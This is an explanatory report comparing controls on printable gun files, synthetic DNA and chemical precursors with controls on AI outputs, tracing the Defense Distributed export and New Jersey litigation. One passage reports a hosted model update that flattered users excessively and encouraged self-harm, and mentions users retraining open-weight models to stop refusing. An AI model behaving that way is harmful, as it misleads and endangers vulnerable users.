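# What the regulation of gun files, synthetic DNA and chemical information suggests for controlling dangerous AI outputs

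## Where law can intervene between instructions and physical harm

Instructions for making something dangerous can take the form of a manual, a digital file for a gun part, the genetic sequence of a virus or an answer from an AI model. They injure no one until somebody follows them to make an object or substance and then uses it. Governments have tried to prevent injuries from printable firearms, synthetic DNA and hazardous chemicals by restricting the instructions themselves, the machines that carry them out or the materials that go into the product. AI models can now write technical instructions on request, so legislators and AI companies face a similar choice between restricting what a model tells people and controlling the machines and materials needed to act on it.

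### The four control points

Suppose a town wants to stop people from blowing plastic whistles at night. Anyone can download a design file, 3D-print a whistle from a spool of plastic, and blow it under a neighbour's window. The town could intervene at four points. It could target the file, which means reaching whoever posted it and every website that carries a copy. It could also regulate the printer through its manufacturers or owners, restrict the plastic through the shops that sell it, or fine the person using the whistle, as most towns would.

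A control point is a stage between an idea and a physical harm where a government can apply a rule. The whistle has four, as do the more serious cases.

| Control point | Printed firearm | Synthetic DNA | Chemicals | Party a regulator has to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design file | Genetic sequence | Written instructions | Authors, publishers, websites, AI companies |
| Tool | 3D printer | DNA synthesizer | Laboratory equipment | Manufacturers, sellers, owners |
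| Material | Plastic, metal parts, parts kits | DNA from a supplier | Precursors | Suppliers and shops |
| Act | Illegal possession or a shooting | Release of a pathogen | An attack | The wrongdoer |

Laws against the harmful act itself are the oldest and least disputed, but they mostly take effect after the damage is done. Rules at earlier points can work sooner, but most of the people they bind intend no harm. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on parties who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly profit from it but might be able to prevent it. One of his examples is an accountant whose client commits fraud. A printer manufacturer or DNA supplier is in much the same position.

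### From a file, an order or a chemical to a finished thing

A design file describes an object in enough detail for a machine to make it. For a 3D printer, the file usually describes the surface of a solid shape. A program called a slicer cuts that shape into thin flat layers, works out the path the printer's nozzle must follow for each one, and writes the result as a list of commands, together with settings such as temperature. The printer then follows those commands, laying down melted plastic one layer at a time. The commands need not identify the object as a coat hook or a gun part. The file's author has already supplied most of the skill needed to make the object. That is why Dan von Sohsten, in *Is Code Protected Speech?*, describes 3D printing as upsetting an old assumption of American gun regulation, that making a firearm takes specialised tools, materials and expertise.

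Ordering synthetic DNA is like ordering a part from a workshop. DNA carries genetic information in the order of its four chemical units, which biologists write as a string of letters. A laboratory that wants a particular gene sends the letters to a commercial supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it. Suppliers around the world do this routinely for life science researchers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025). Christine Wormuth, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, calls this the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". The supplier also learns from each order what the customer wants and who the customer is, as IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) points out. (IFP is a think tank that campaigns for mandatory screening, a check of the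 order and the customer before the supplier fills the order.) A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so there is no supplier and no order for an outsider to see.

A precursor is a chemical with lawful uses that is also an ingredient of an explosive, a drug or a chemical weapon. Some ordinary cold medicines contain one. Nearly everyone who buys a precursor wants it for a lawful purpose, and their purchases look the same as those of the few who don't. IFP observes that a seller can learn far more about a customer's intentions from a DNA sequence than from an order for common laboratory equipment. An order for a common chemical is more like the equipment order, because the seller learns only the quantity and whatever the buyer chooses to say.

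### Hosted and open-weight AI models

An AI model that answers questions consists largely of its weights, the numbers that turn a request into a response. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so every request passes through the provider. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can copy, run and alter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a finer scale, from models no outsider can use to models whose developers also release the code and training data. For a regulator, the important distinction on that scale is whether the weights can be downloaded.

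A provider that hosts its model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, refuse requests and change or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. The company updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off its filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

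Two things weaken this contrast. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual users, though a determined person can find or keep a copy. The largest open-weight models also still take considerable computing resources and expertise to run and retrain. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore attributes this misuse risk mainly to well-resourced actors, but warns that a single altered version can then spread to many other people. The same lack of central control also has benefits, since it lets researchers examine open models, developers adapt them to neglected languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

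A hosted model resembles a DNA supplier in that someone can refuse a customer's request. An open-weight model is more like a design file on the internet.

### Six questions about enforcement

Whether a government can enforce a control, and whether the control is worth enforcing, depends on the answers to six questions.

1. How many parties must comply? IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA in the world, with about 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union. A few governments could reach most of those firms. Nobody has a list of everyone who owns a 3D printer.
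2. Can people copy the controlled thing at no cost? A supplier has to make each batch of DNA or chemicals again, while a file or a set of model weights multiplies freely. In 2016 a federal appeals court gave weight to this point when it refused to let gun files go online during a lawsuit. As von Sohsten recounts, the majority reasoned that nobody could ever recall the files, so a mistaken release would do permanent damage.
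3. Can the controller see the user? A DNA supplier has at least a name and a delivery address. A website that gives files away may have neither, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot watch what people do with their copies.
4. Can anyone test compliance? Under the US policy on synthetic DNA of November 2026, a federal standards agency will verify screening tools and run trial attacks on them and on suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* contrasts this with the earlier patchwork, in which suppliers vouched for themselves. A useful test also counts false positives, the harmless items that a screening system flags as dangerous.
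5. Does the law allow the control? In the United States this is largely a question about free speech when the rule concerns a design, and much less so when it concerns a material.
6. Did anyone measure an effect on harm? A government can have good answers to the other five and still not know whether the rule protected anybody.

### Compliance, harm and substitution

Compliance with a rule does not necessarily mean that harm has fallen. Regulators can count certified suppliers, deleted files and refused sales, but not the attacks that never happened. Where attacks are very rare, even a long record provides little evidence of whether a rule works. IFP acknowledges that there are no known cases of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. Because the known count was already zero before screening began, even full compliance could not show a decline.

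A precaution can also reduce harm when few people take it. IFP's example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried the device, because thieves could not tell which ones did. IFP expects DNA screening to deter attackers similarly if they cannot tell which suppliers screen. The analogy is plausible, but biological attacks are too rare to compare from one year to the next, as a city can do with car thefts.

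The opposite problem is more common because of substitution, in which wrongdoers shift to another source, tool or material after a government controls the first. If every shop in the whistle town stopped selling printer plastic, people could carve whistles out of wood, and the nights would be no quieter even though every shop had complied.

How much substitution weakens a control depends on how hard the alternatives are to obtain or use. IFP and its research partners assessed more than 200 other possible points of intervention in biology, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. People can improvise some laboratory supplies, and others matter only to a narrow class of projects. Almost every route to an engineered pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and few firms can make gene-length pieces accurately. But IFP's modelling suggests that screening achieves almost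 nothing when only a tenth or a fifth of suppliers do it, and that the benefit rises steeply only once more than half take part. These figures come from an advocate's model of how an attacker would behave, and there are no attacks to check it against, but the mechanism is simply that attackers can switch to suppliers that don't screen. The November 2026 policy also leaves room for substitution because, as NTI notes, its rules bind recipients of federal research money but not privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

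For AI models, the same idea is called marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding one more changes little. But the same report points out that a series of releases can add a great deal of risk even if each adds only an acceptable amount.

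### What US free speech law permits

Much of the legal conflict over instructions has been in the United States, where the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". How it affects a control depends partly on when the government acts and partly on what it punishes.

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, rather than punishing it afterwards. *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, from the US government commission CECC, traces American hostility to prior restraint back to England, where until 1695 nobody could lawfully publish without the approval of state or church. The Supreme Court first struck down a prior restraint in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota judge had issued a gag order against two journalists who accused local politicians of colluding with gangsters, and the journalists won by five votes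 to four, according to the Free Speech Center. The Court left room for exceptions, such as blocking publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime.

Forty years later, the Nixon administration tried and failed to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that any prior restraint comes to it "bearing a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". According to First Amendment Watch, the Court did not spell out a test for overcoming that presumption, so a government that wants to block a dangerous file cannot know in advance how much danger would be enough. Courts are more willing to allow punishment after publication, but by then other people may have copies. A file for a machine also may not count as speech at all. In February 2026, a federal appeals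 court rejected the claim that all computer code is speech.

Lawmakers must also choose between content rules, which forbid anyone to share certain information for any reason, and intent rules, which punish people only if they share it with a guilty state of mind. The federal statute on bomb-making instructions is an intent rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), teaching or distributing such information is a crime if the speaker intends someone to use it in a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one.

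In December 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the part of the statute that rests on knowledge. Judge Steven Agee (2025), in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, wrote for a majority of two that such teaching is integral to the crime it makes possible and so falls outside the First Amendment. The majority added that the speaker must have the knowledge while teaching, so an author who addresses a broad audience and only later learns of one violent reader has not broken this part of the law.

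Judge Roger Gregory argued in dissent that prosecutors can prove knowledge too easily, since a jury may infer it from a failure to look into suspicious circumstances (excerpted on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy in *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make*, 2025). A professor who received a threatening letter from an audience member before a lecture on combustion might decide not to speak. Gregory also argued that the statute burdens the speaker without keeping the information from the listener, who can find much of it in reference books.

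Five weeks later, a different panel of the same court set a limit on what can be punished. Judge Wynn (2026), in *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi*, threw out the convictions of a lecturer who had urged followers to train with a militant group abroad after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The lecturer had set out no concrete criminal plan and given no operational help with any particular offence. Both rulings bind only the five states of the Fourth Circuit. Eugene Volokh (2004), in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, found that the Supreme Court had never directly addressed speech that gives criminals useful information.

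An intent rule therefore works better against a teacher with a known student than against a website with anonymous visitors. Someone who posts a file publicly usually knows nothing about any particular reader, and the rule leaves the file in circulation unless prosecutors can show that the poster meant it to help someone commit a crime.

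## Export law and the first printable gun files, 2013 to 2021

Export law let the US government restrict gun files without proving that the publisher wanted anyone to commit a crime. In 2013 the State Department used it against Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit that published files for printable guns and gun parts. Cody Wilson had founded the group a year earlier to make the state's ability to regulate firearms, in von Sohsten's words, "technologically irrelevant". The dispute lasted eight years, went through two federal appeals courts, and ended with a different department enforcing a narrower rule.

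### The 2013 letter and the copies

In early May 2013 Defense Distributed posted files for a single-shot pistol made largely of plastic. On May 8 the State Department wrote that the group might have released controlled technical data without permission. It told the group to take the files down immediately and apply for rulings on whether they needed a licence. Violations can bring fines of more than a million dollars and up to 20 years in prison. Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, later wrote that the group had "no practical choice" but to obey, in her dissent in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016).

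The group obeyed, but by then many other people had the files. Smithsonian Magazine, in *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*, reported 100,000 downloads in the first two days. The ABA Journal reported that people had already posted copies abroad, where US authorities could not reach them. Wilson promised to clear his own servers but told a reporter that removing the data from public access might be "an impossible standard". More than three years later, the Fifth Circuit noted that other websites were still sharing all of the original files.

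### Why posting a file counted as an export

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the president control exports of "defense articles". Presidents have delegated that power to the State Department, which lists these articles on the US Munitions List and requires a licence to export them. In 2013 the list covered ordinary rifles and pistols as well as military weapons. It also covered "technical data", the information needed to design, make or repair a listed item.

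The department's regulations defined "export" to include disclosing technical data to a foreign person, in the United States or abroad. Because foreigners can open a public web page, the department treated posting a gun file online as an export, so the publisher needed permission first.

Under this reasoning, Americans could still lawfully make the guns for their own use, and a publisher could lawfully give the files to other Americans. The Justice Department acknowledged in a 2018 court brief that export law gave the State Department no authority to prohibit people from making or owning printed guns at home. Of the four control points, the State Department regulated the design rather than the tool. It restricted exports of the files that ran the desktop milling machine Defense Distributed sold for cutting metal gun parts, but not exports of the machine itself.

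Edith Jones thought the department had read the word "export" too broadly. The word ordinarily means shipping goods to another country, usually for trade, and in nearly forty years the department had never enforced the rules against anyone for posting files on the internet. The regulations also exempted information in the public domain, such as the contents of libraries and newsstands. Foreigners use those too, so she saw no sense in leaving the internet out of the exemption.

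A publisher who was unsure whether a file needed a licence could ask for a ruling, which under the regulations was supposed to take about 45 days. Defense Distributed waited nearly two years, and the files stayed off its site in the meantime. If the department then refused a licence, the regulations allowed no appeal to a court.

### The Texas lawsuit and the settlement

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the licensing requirement was a prior restraint. A month later the State Department finally ruled that only some of the files needed a licence. The group asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would let it publish while the case continued. A district judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

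The majority noted that nobody could recall a file released by mistake. The original files were already online, but an injunction would also let the group post files it had not yet released, including those for making metal rifle parts. The majority wrote that the world might be full of small arms, but it was not yet full of people who could make untraceable ones with almost no skill. The judges did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

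Edith Jones did address that question in her dissent. The government had argued that the files were functional because they let a user produce a gun "at the push of a button". She answered that the user still had to supply software, a printer, materials and know-how, so a design file differed from a blueprint only in degree. She also objected that the rule would apply to any hobbyist who discussed gun-making on a web page, since a foreigner might read it.

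In April 2018 the government still maintained in the Texas court that the controls protected national security. Later that month it agreed to a tentative settlement that gave Defense Distributed most of what it wanted. The State Department promised to propose taking the files off the Munitions List, to suspend the restriction while it prepared the new rule, and to send the group a letter approving the files for unlimited release.

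Officials later defended the change by saying that ordinary firearms gave the United States no critical military advantage. But according to von Sohsten, a State Department spokesman also confirmed that the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on free speech grounds. Wilson gave a third explanation in The Washington Times (2018), arguing that a government victory would have obliged the State Department to police all gun data online. He was not a neutral observer, but the difficulty was real, because the department had acted against one publisher and its reasoning applied to everyone who posted a similar file.

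### The Seattle injunctions and the Commerce rule

On July 27, 2018, the department issued its *Temporary Modification of Category I of the United States Munitions List* (2018), which lifted the restriction, and Defense Distributed reposted its files the same day. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle three days later. Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the change the day after that, and the group took the files down again. (New Jersey's attorney general had also threatened it with legal action.)

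Lasnik extended the block in August in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2018), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. His reasons were mainly procedural. The department had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice before removing an item from the list, and nothing indicated that it had considered the particular dangers of plastic guns, which metal detectors may miss. He assumed that the group had a free speech right to share the files but found the burden on that right tolerable, because the group could still mail or email them within the United States.

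From August to November 2018, Defense Distributed mailed drives containing the files to customers who ordered them, according to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Judge Lasnik permanently struck down the temporary modification in November 2019.

Two months later the government tried again with full regulations. The State Department took most non-military firearms and their technical data off the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department, which would use export controls on AI models in June 2026, took over their regulation. Commerce's rules normally exempt anything already published, so a publisher could have escaped control by posting a file publicly. Many of the public comments on the proposal raised this problem, and Commerce excluded gun files from the exemption.

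Under the exception, a publisher needs a licence before posting a file online if the file is ready for a 3D printer or similar machine to make a complete firearm or its frame or receiver. The frame or receiver is the part that holds the others together, and federal law treats it as the gun. *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), a Commerce Department notice in the Federal Register, explains that such files include design files that software can turn into machine commands with little or no further work by the user.

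The states sued again. In March 2020 a second Seattle judge, Richard Jones of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, found that the new rule appeared narrower than the old one, which had covered technical data for gun parts generally, whether or not it was posted online. His *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020) kept the gun files under State Department control. In *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, the gun control group Everytown later endorsed the states' argument that the transfer would "effectively deregulate" the files. Everytown was right that the new rule covered less, but "effectively deregulate" is an overstatement because the rule still required a licence.

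In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit reversed Judge Richard Jones's ruling by two votes to one. Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions to put an item on the Munitions List, and the majority read the same provision as covering decisions to remove one. It found that the Commerce rule was also unreviewable, so it did not consider whether the transfer was wise. Judge Robert Whaley, dissenting, objected that the majority's reading let the new system escape oversight. Control of the files passed to Commerce on May 26, 2021.

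### An obedient publisher and uncontrollable copies

Measured against the six questions, export control worked best on Defense Distributed, the party that the government could name. It had a US address, lawyers and a public website that officials could visit to check compliance. It took its files down in 2013 and again in 2018. When it resumed online distribution in 2020, it screened visitors and refused the files to people outside the United States. It also excludes unlicensed people in New Jersey, which in 2018 made it a crime to supply the files to them.

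That change also affected what the publisher could learn about the people who received its files. In 2013 anyone could download them directly from the site. A publisher that screens its visitors is more like a DNA supplier, because it has to learn something about each recipient before sending anything.

None of this affected the copies already downloaded. Anyone who downloaded a file in May 2013 could republish it for free, and many who did were abroad or anonymous. In two days, the number of parties who had to comply went from one to an unknown number. A licensing rule works by controlling files before they are published, but the State Department sent its letter afterward.

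The control's legal basis was also weaker than its long survival suggests. In eight years, no court ruled on whether the First Amendment allows the government to require a licence for posting a gun file. The Fifth Circuit left the question open, Lasnik declined to "wade through" it, and the Ninth Circuit decided the case on other grounds. The same uncertainty applied to the Commerce rule.

### Whether slowing the main source helped

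The best defence of the control is that a file can be online and still be hard to find. Most people who are mildly curious about printing a gun will look in the obvious place and give up if the file isn't there. At a hearing before Lasnik in August 2018, the publisher's lawyer argued that other gun files were already online and that his client could legally mail its files to everyone in the country. Jeffrey Rupert, a lawyer for Washington state, replied that files on "the far reaches of the internet" were different from files that anyone could find, according to a press report carried by Washington Courts.

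Lasnik sided with the state. He reasoned that a rule aimed at foreigners had also made the files harder for Americans to find, because there is no separate domestic internet. Open posting by the best-known publisher could still do harm, even though a skilled searcher might be able to find a copy elsewhere.

This is plausible, but nobody in the case seems to have tested it. The Cato Institute, in *Yes, Washington, First Amendment Even Protects Firearm Blueprints*, objected that the files had been easily available for years. Lasnik wrote in 2018 that it was not clear how available they were. He added in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2019) that the government's record contained no evidence that they had been widely available before July 2018. This can be reconciled with the Fifth Circuit's statement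 that all of the original files were still circulating in 2016, because Lasnik's finding concerns whether many people could easily get copies and the Fifth Circuit's concerns whether copies existed. Settling the question would have required a count of later downloads or a test of how long an ordinary user needed to find a copy. The only dated figure is the 100,000 downloads from the first two days.

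There is better evidence that the control delayed the release of files that were not yet public when the government acted. Defense Distributed posted no new files between the 2013 letter and the Fifth Circuit's ruling in 2016, although it had more ready and said it wanted to release them.

While the government held back one publisher's work, more capable designs appeared elsewhere as substitutes. Edith Jones pointed out that by 2016 anyone could find files online for largely plastic handguns that fired six or eight shots, whereas the 2013 pistol fired one. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute that studies the arms trade, judged that the 2018 reversal might have only a limited immediate effect on the spread of small arms. It was more concerned that the reversal could weaken export controls on technical data in general.

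The State Department justified the restriction by predicting that undetectable guns would help assassins, terrorists and countries under arms embargoes. To show that the restriction prevented any of this, it would have needed to compare how many people abroad printed guns when the files were online with how many did when the main source was closed. It gave the courts only the prediction, which the Fifth Circuit accepted as enough to keep the files offline while the case continued.

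## New Jersey's ban on distributing gun-printing files

Export law did not stop Americans from sharing gun files with one another. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give the files to almost anyone in the state. Defense Distributed sued with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, ruled against them. The court set out a test for when the First Amendment covers computer code but did not decide whether the amendment covers these files.

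### What the law forbids

New Jersey first acted in July 2018, when its attorney general sent Defense Distributed a letter telling it to stop publishing printable-gun files for New Jersey residents by August 1 or face a lawsuit under the state's public nuisance and negligence laws. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), which the group's lawyers later filed with the Supreme Court, reports that he also urged its internet providers to drop it.

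Governor Phil Murphy signed the statute that November. It made it a crime to use a 3D printer to make a gun, receiver, magazine or other gun component without being registered or licensed as a manufacturer under state law. It also made it a crime to distribute, to anyone in New Jersey without that registration or license, design files or other digital models that "may be used to program" a printer to make any of those things.

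The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning firearms and amending N.J.S.2C:39-9* (2022) defines both 3D printers and distribution broadly. A 3D printer is any computer-driven machine that can produce a solid object from a digital model, which appears to include milling machines. To "distribute" a file includes lending, displaying, advertising or offering it, with or without payment.

The ban is a content rule, so prosecutors need not show that the distributor wanted anyone to commit a crime. It covers files for magazines and small parts, which the federal Commerce Department rule leaves out. But it applies only when the recipient is in New Jersey, so a Texas publisher can send the same file to another Texan without breaking it.

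The National Rifle Association called the bill redundant because making a gun without a state manufacturer's licence was already illegal, according to JURIST's *New Jersey governor signs gun control bill to prohibit 3D printed firearms* (2018). That objection applies to the ban on printing but not to the ban on distribution, which can punish someone who never makes a gun.

In 2022, legislators raised several of the state's ghost gun offences from third-degree to second-degree crimes, according to *Ghost Guns in New Jersey*, a summary by the gun control group Giffords. Distributing a file is now a second-degree crime, which in New Jersey normally means five to ten years in prison.

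### How Defense Distributed responded

Defense Distributed stopped mailing its files on drives in November 2018, the month the statute passed. When it went back online in 2020, it used encrypted transfers in place of open downloads. Its screening turns away anyone who lives in New Jersey, or is there at the time, without a federal firearms licence, as the Third Circuit noted. (The statute asks about state registration or licensing, so the group's filter does not match the law exactly.)

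The law changed the conduct of Defense Distributed, the publisher that officials most wanted to stop. At the signing ceremony, according to Blackman and Flores, the attorney general named Cody Wilson and his supporters and warned, "we will come after you." Defense Distributed complied while it fought the law in court. It had an established website and was already turning away foreign visitors, so it could manage to exclude people in New Jersey too. A hobbyist who posts a file on a public forum has no comparable way to exclude them.

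The files were also circulating widely by then. According to Blackman and Flores, people had downloaded them millions of times during the group's earlier periods of open publication. A ban on distribution applies to a person who passes one of those copies to someone in New Jersey, but not to a person who only keeps one.

The parties spent years litigating which court should hear the case. The plaintiffs sued in Texas in July 2018. A judge there dismissed the case for lack of authority over New Jersey's attorney general, the Fifth Circuit revived it, and in 2021 the Texas court transferred the claims against the attorney general to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that the transfer was wrong. Because the claims had already left its territory, it could only tell the Texas court to ask for them back, and the New Jersey court refused to return them.

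In September 2023 the New Jersey court dismissed the complaint because the plaintiffs had not said enough about what the files expressed. The judge told them what else he needed and offered them a chance to add it, but they declined and appealed.

### Why the law was clear enough

The Constitution's guarantee of due process makes a criminal law void if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids. The plaintiffs conceded that the statute clearly covered some of their files, but they objected to the words "may be used", because a file that one programmer can use to print a gun may be useless to another.

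Judge Cheryl Krause, who wrote the Third Circuit's opinion, answered that the statute concerns what the file can do, regardless of its owner's skill. It covers only design files and other digital models that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part. A jury can hear evidence on whether a particular file meets that description, and must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. In her view, a law is vague when it is unclear what fact prosecutors have to prove, not merely because that fact is sometimes hard to prove.

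That answer is convincing for a file that is ready to print, but less so for one that needs repair or conversion first, since almost any drawing of a gun part could be used to make the part with enough work. The Commerce Department's rule deals with this by covering only files that are nearly ready to print. New Jersey's statute has no such limit, and Krause left the close cases to juries.

The plaintiffs also argued that the law violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms. The court did not rule on the substance of that claim, because nobody on the plaintiffs' side said they had tried to print a gun and been prevented.

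### The older cases about code

The free speech claim depended on a distinction between coverage and protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if judges must test restrictions on it against the amendment. It protects the activity only if the restriction fails that test. If the amendment does not cover an activity, the government can restrict it without special justification.

The plaintiffs argued that the First Amendment covers all code. They relied on three appeals court rulings from around 2000, which lawyers often cite for the idea that "code is speech". All three concerned software for encrypting or decrypting information, and two arose from export controls like those later used against Defense Distributed.

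Much of the argument concerned the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write and read source code, which uses words and symbols. A computer can run it only after another program translates it into object code, which people do not normally read.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method without first obtaining an export licence. The Ninth Circuit found that source code counted as expression in cryptography because cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. The court gave no opinion on object code. It later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding, though Krause still found it useful.

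The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Another professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas. What the code does would matter later, when a court applied intermediate scrutiny, which allows a restriction if it serves an important public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules would pass that test.

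*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, while what a program communicates to an ordinary user may or may not be. It considered code that one programmer shares with another, including object code, to be speech. The court still upheld the law against distributing the program, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any information it conveyed.

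Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit departed from a consensus formed by these cases and a 2022 ruling from the District of Columbia. They are right about *Junger*, whose reasoning Krause openly rejected. *Corley* supports their claim less, since the Second Circuit had already placed some uses of code outside the First Amendment. In the 2022 case, as they acknowledge, the government had conceded that the First Amendment applied.

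### The Third Circuit's test

Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that a court cannot assume it does. A party claiming coverage must show that the use of the code at issue communicates ideas. The amendment does not cover purely functional code, meaning code with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

She rejected the comparison with a musical score because music is expressive whenever anyone writes or plays it, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She also reasoned that being able to teach somebody something does not by itself make code protected speech. In an example she borrowed from the law professor Orin Kerr, robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free speech right to do it. She added that if all code were protected speech, laws against spreading computer viruses would be in doubt.

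The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information and that sharing information is speech. Krause compared the files with navigation charts. Courts have treated an aeronautical chart, though full of information, as a technical tool, closer to a compass than to a book. In one such ruling, the court contrasted charts with a book about mushrooms, which it treated as pure thought and expression. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the opinion for other technical instructions, because it suggests that a manual written for people has a stronger claim to be covered as speech than a file that a machine follows.

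The Third Circuit listed five things for a court to examine:

1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how the writer or user interacts with it;
3. who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
4. what the code is for, which may be performing a task, expressing an idea or both;
5. what it communicates, if anything.

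An engineering teacher might send students the whistle file and ask them to study how the shape of the air chamber changes the note. The recipients are people, the purpose is teaching, and the file conveys an idea about sound. A company might send the same file straight to a factory's printers to make whistles. Under the Third Circuit's test, the teacher has a much better claim to coverage than the company.

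A test that depends on context is awkward to apply to something people can copy. The teacher's file does not change when a student forwards it to a factory. An online publisher also serves both visitors who want to study a design and visitors who want to print it, and Krause did not explain how a court should treat a file sent to both.

### Why the status of the files remains open

The court never applied its five indicators to a gun file, because the plaintiffs had not described their files in enough detail. The complaint listed file formats without explaining which were design files and which were ready for a machine. It mentioned files "concerning" a particular pistol, which could have meant printing instructions or a history of the weapon. It also included plain text about federal gun laws, although New Jersey's statute does not restrict such text. To show that the files were expressive,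 it alleged only that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value.

Krause found that the plaintiffs had not shown which of their files the statute prohibited, or given facts from which a court could tell whether those files expressed anything. She acknowledged that design files for physical objects do not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code, and left that problem for another case. The court also did not consider whether the law was a prior restraint or discriminated by content.

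The ruling leaves New Jersey's law in force without establishing that the First Amendment permits it. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so these plaintiffs cannot file a better complaint. Another publisher could bring a similar challenge with a complaint that fully describes a single file, and the outcome would be hard to predict.

### The objections and the Supreme Court petition

Wilson called the decision "a purposeful evasion of the question", in remarks that Courthouse News published. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) complained that it rested largely on legal technicalities. The criticism has some merit, because Krause's opinion opens by describing files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. That description is in tension with her later finding that the complaint did not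 show what the files were. But the plaintiffs had been told what the complaint lacked and chose not to supply it.

Flores (2026), in *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*, objected to requiring publishers to plead "file-by-file" that their files are expressive. That would be a heavy burden for a site with a large catalogue. Describing one file in detail might have been enough to get a ruling, but it would also have shown how easily the file could be used to make a gun.

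Blackman and Flores's more substantial argument is that courts should treat code as speech first and then ask when the government may punish it. They point out that courts already do this with threats and incitement, which also have practical effects. They add, as Edith Jones did in her 2016 dissent, that the gun files make nothing without a good deal of human work. They also argue that the Third Circuit's approach can force a publisher to provide an expert-level technical explanation before the case has properly begun.

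The Third Circuit's opinion suggests the reply that a threat works only by frightening someone, while code can act on a machine without anyone reading it. Krause also cited *Corley* to argue that a brief human action, such as starting a program, does not turn a functional product into speech. Printing a gun takes more than a brief action, so the disagreement is partly about how much human effort it takes to turn the file into a weapon.

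New Jersey's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, answered the critics with a policy argument. After the ruling, she wrote that printed guns would let anyone, including felons and domestic abusers, get an untraceable weapon without a background check, according to Courthouse News. A court would consider this reason for the law only after deciding that the First Amendment applied.

The order of the questions therefore matters in practice. The Third Circuit's approach requires the publisher to produce evidence first, whereas *Junger* would require the state to show that its ban serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. New Jersey might well succeed in showing this, as the federal government did in *Corley*.

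The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on April 10, 2026 (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court in August. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, according to the docket (No. 26-184, U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*). The Court asked for a response anyway on September 24, which suggests some interest but does not mean it will take the case. The state filed its brief opposing review on November 25, and the petition was still pending in early December.

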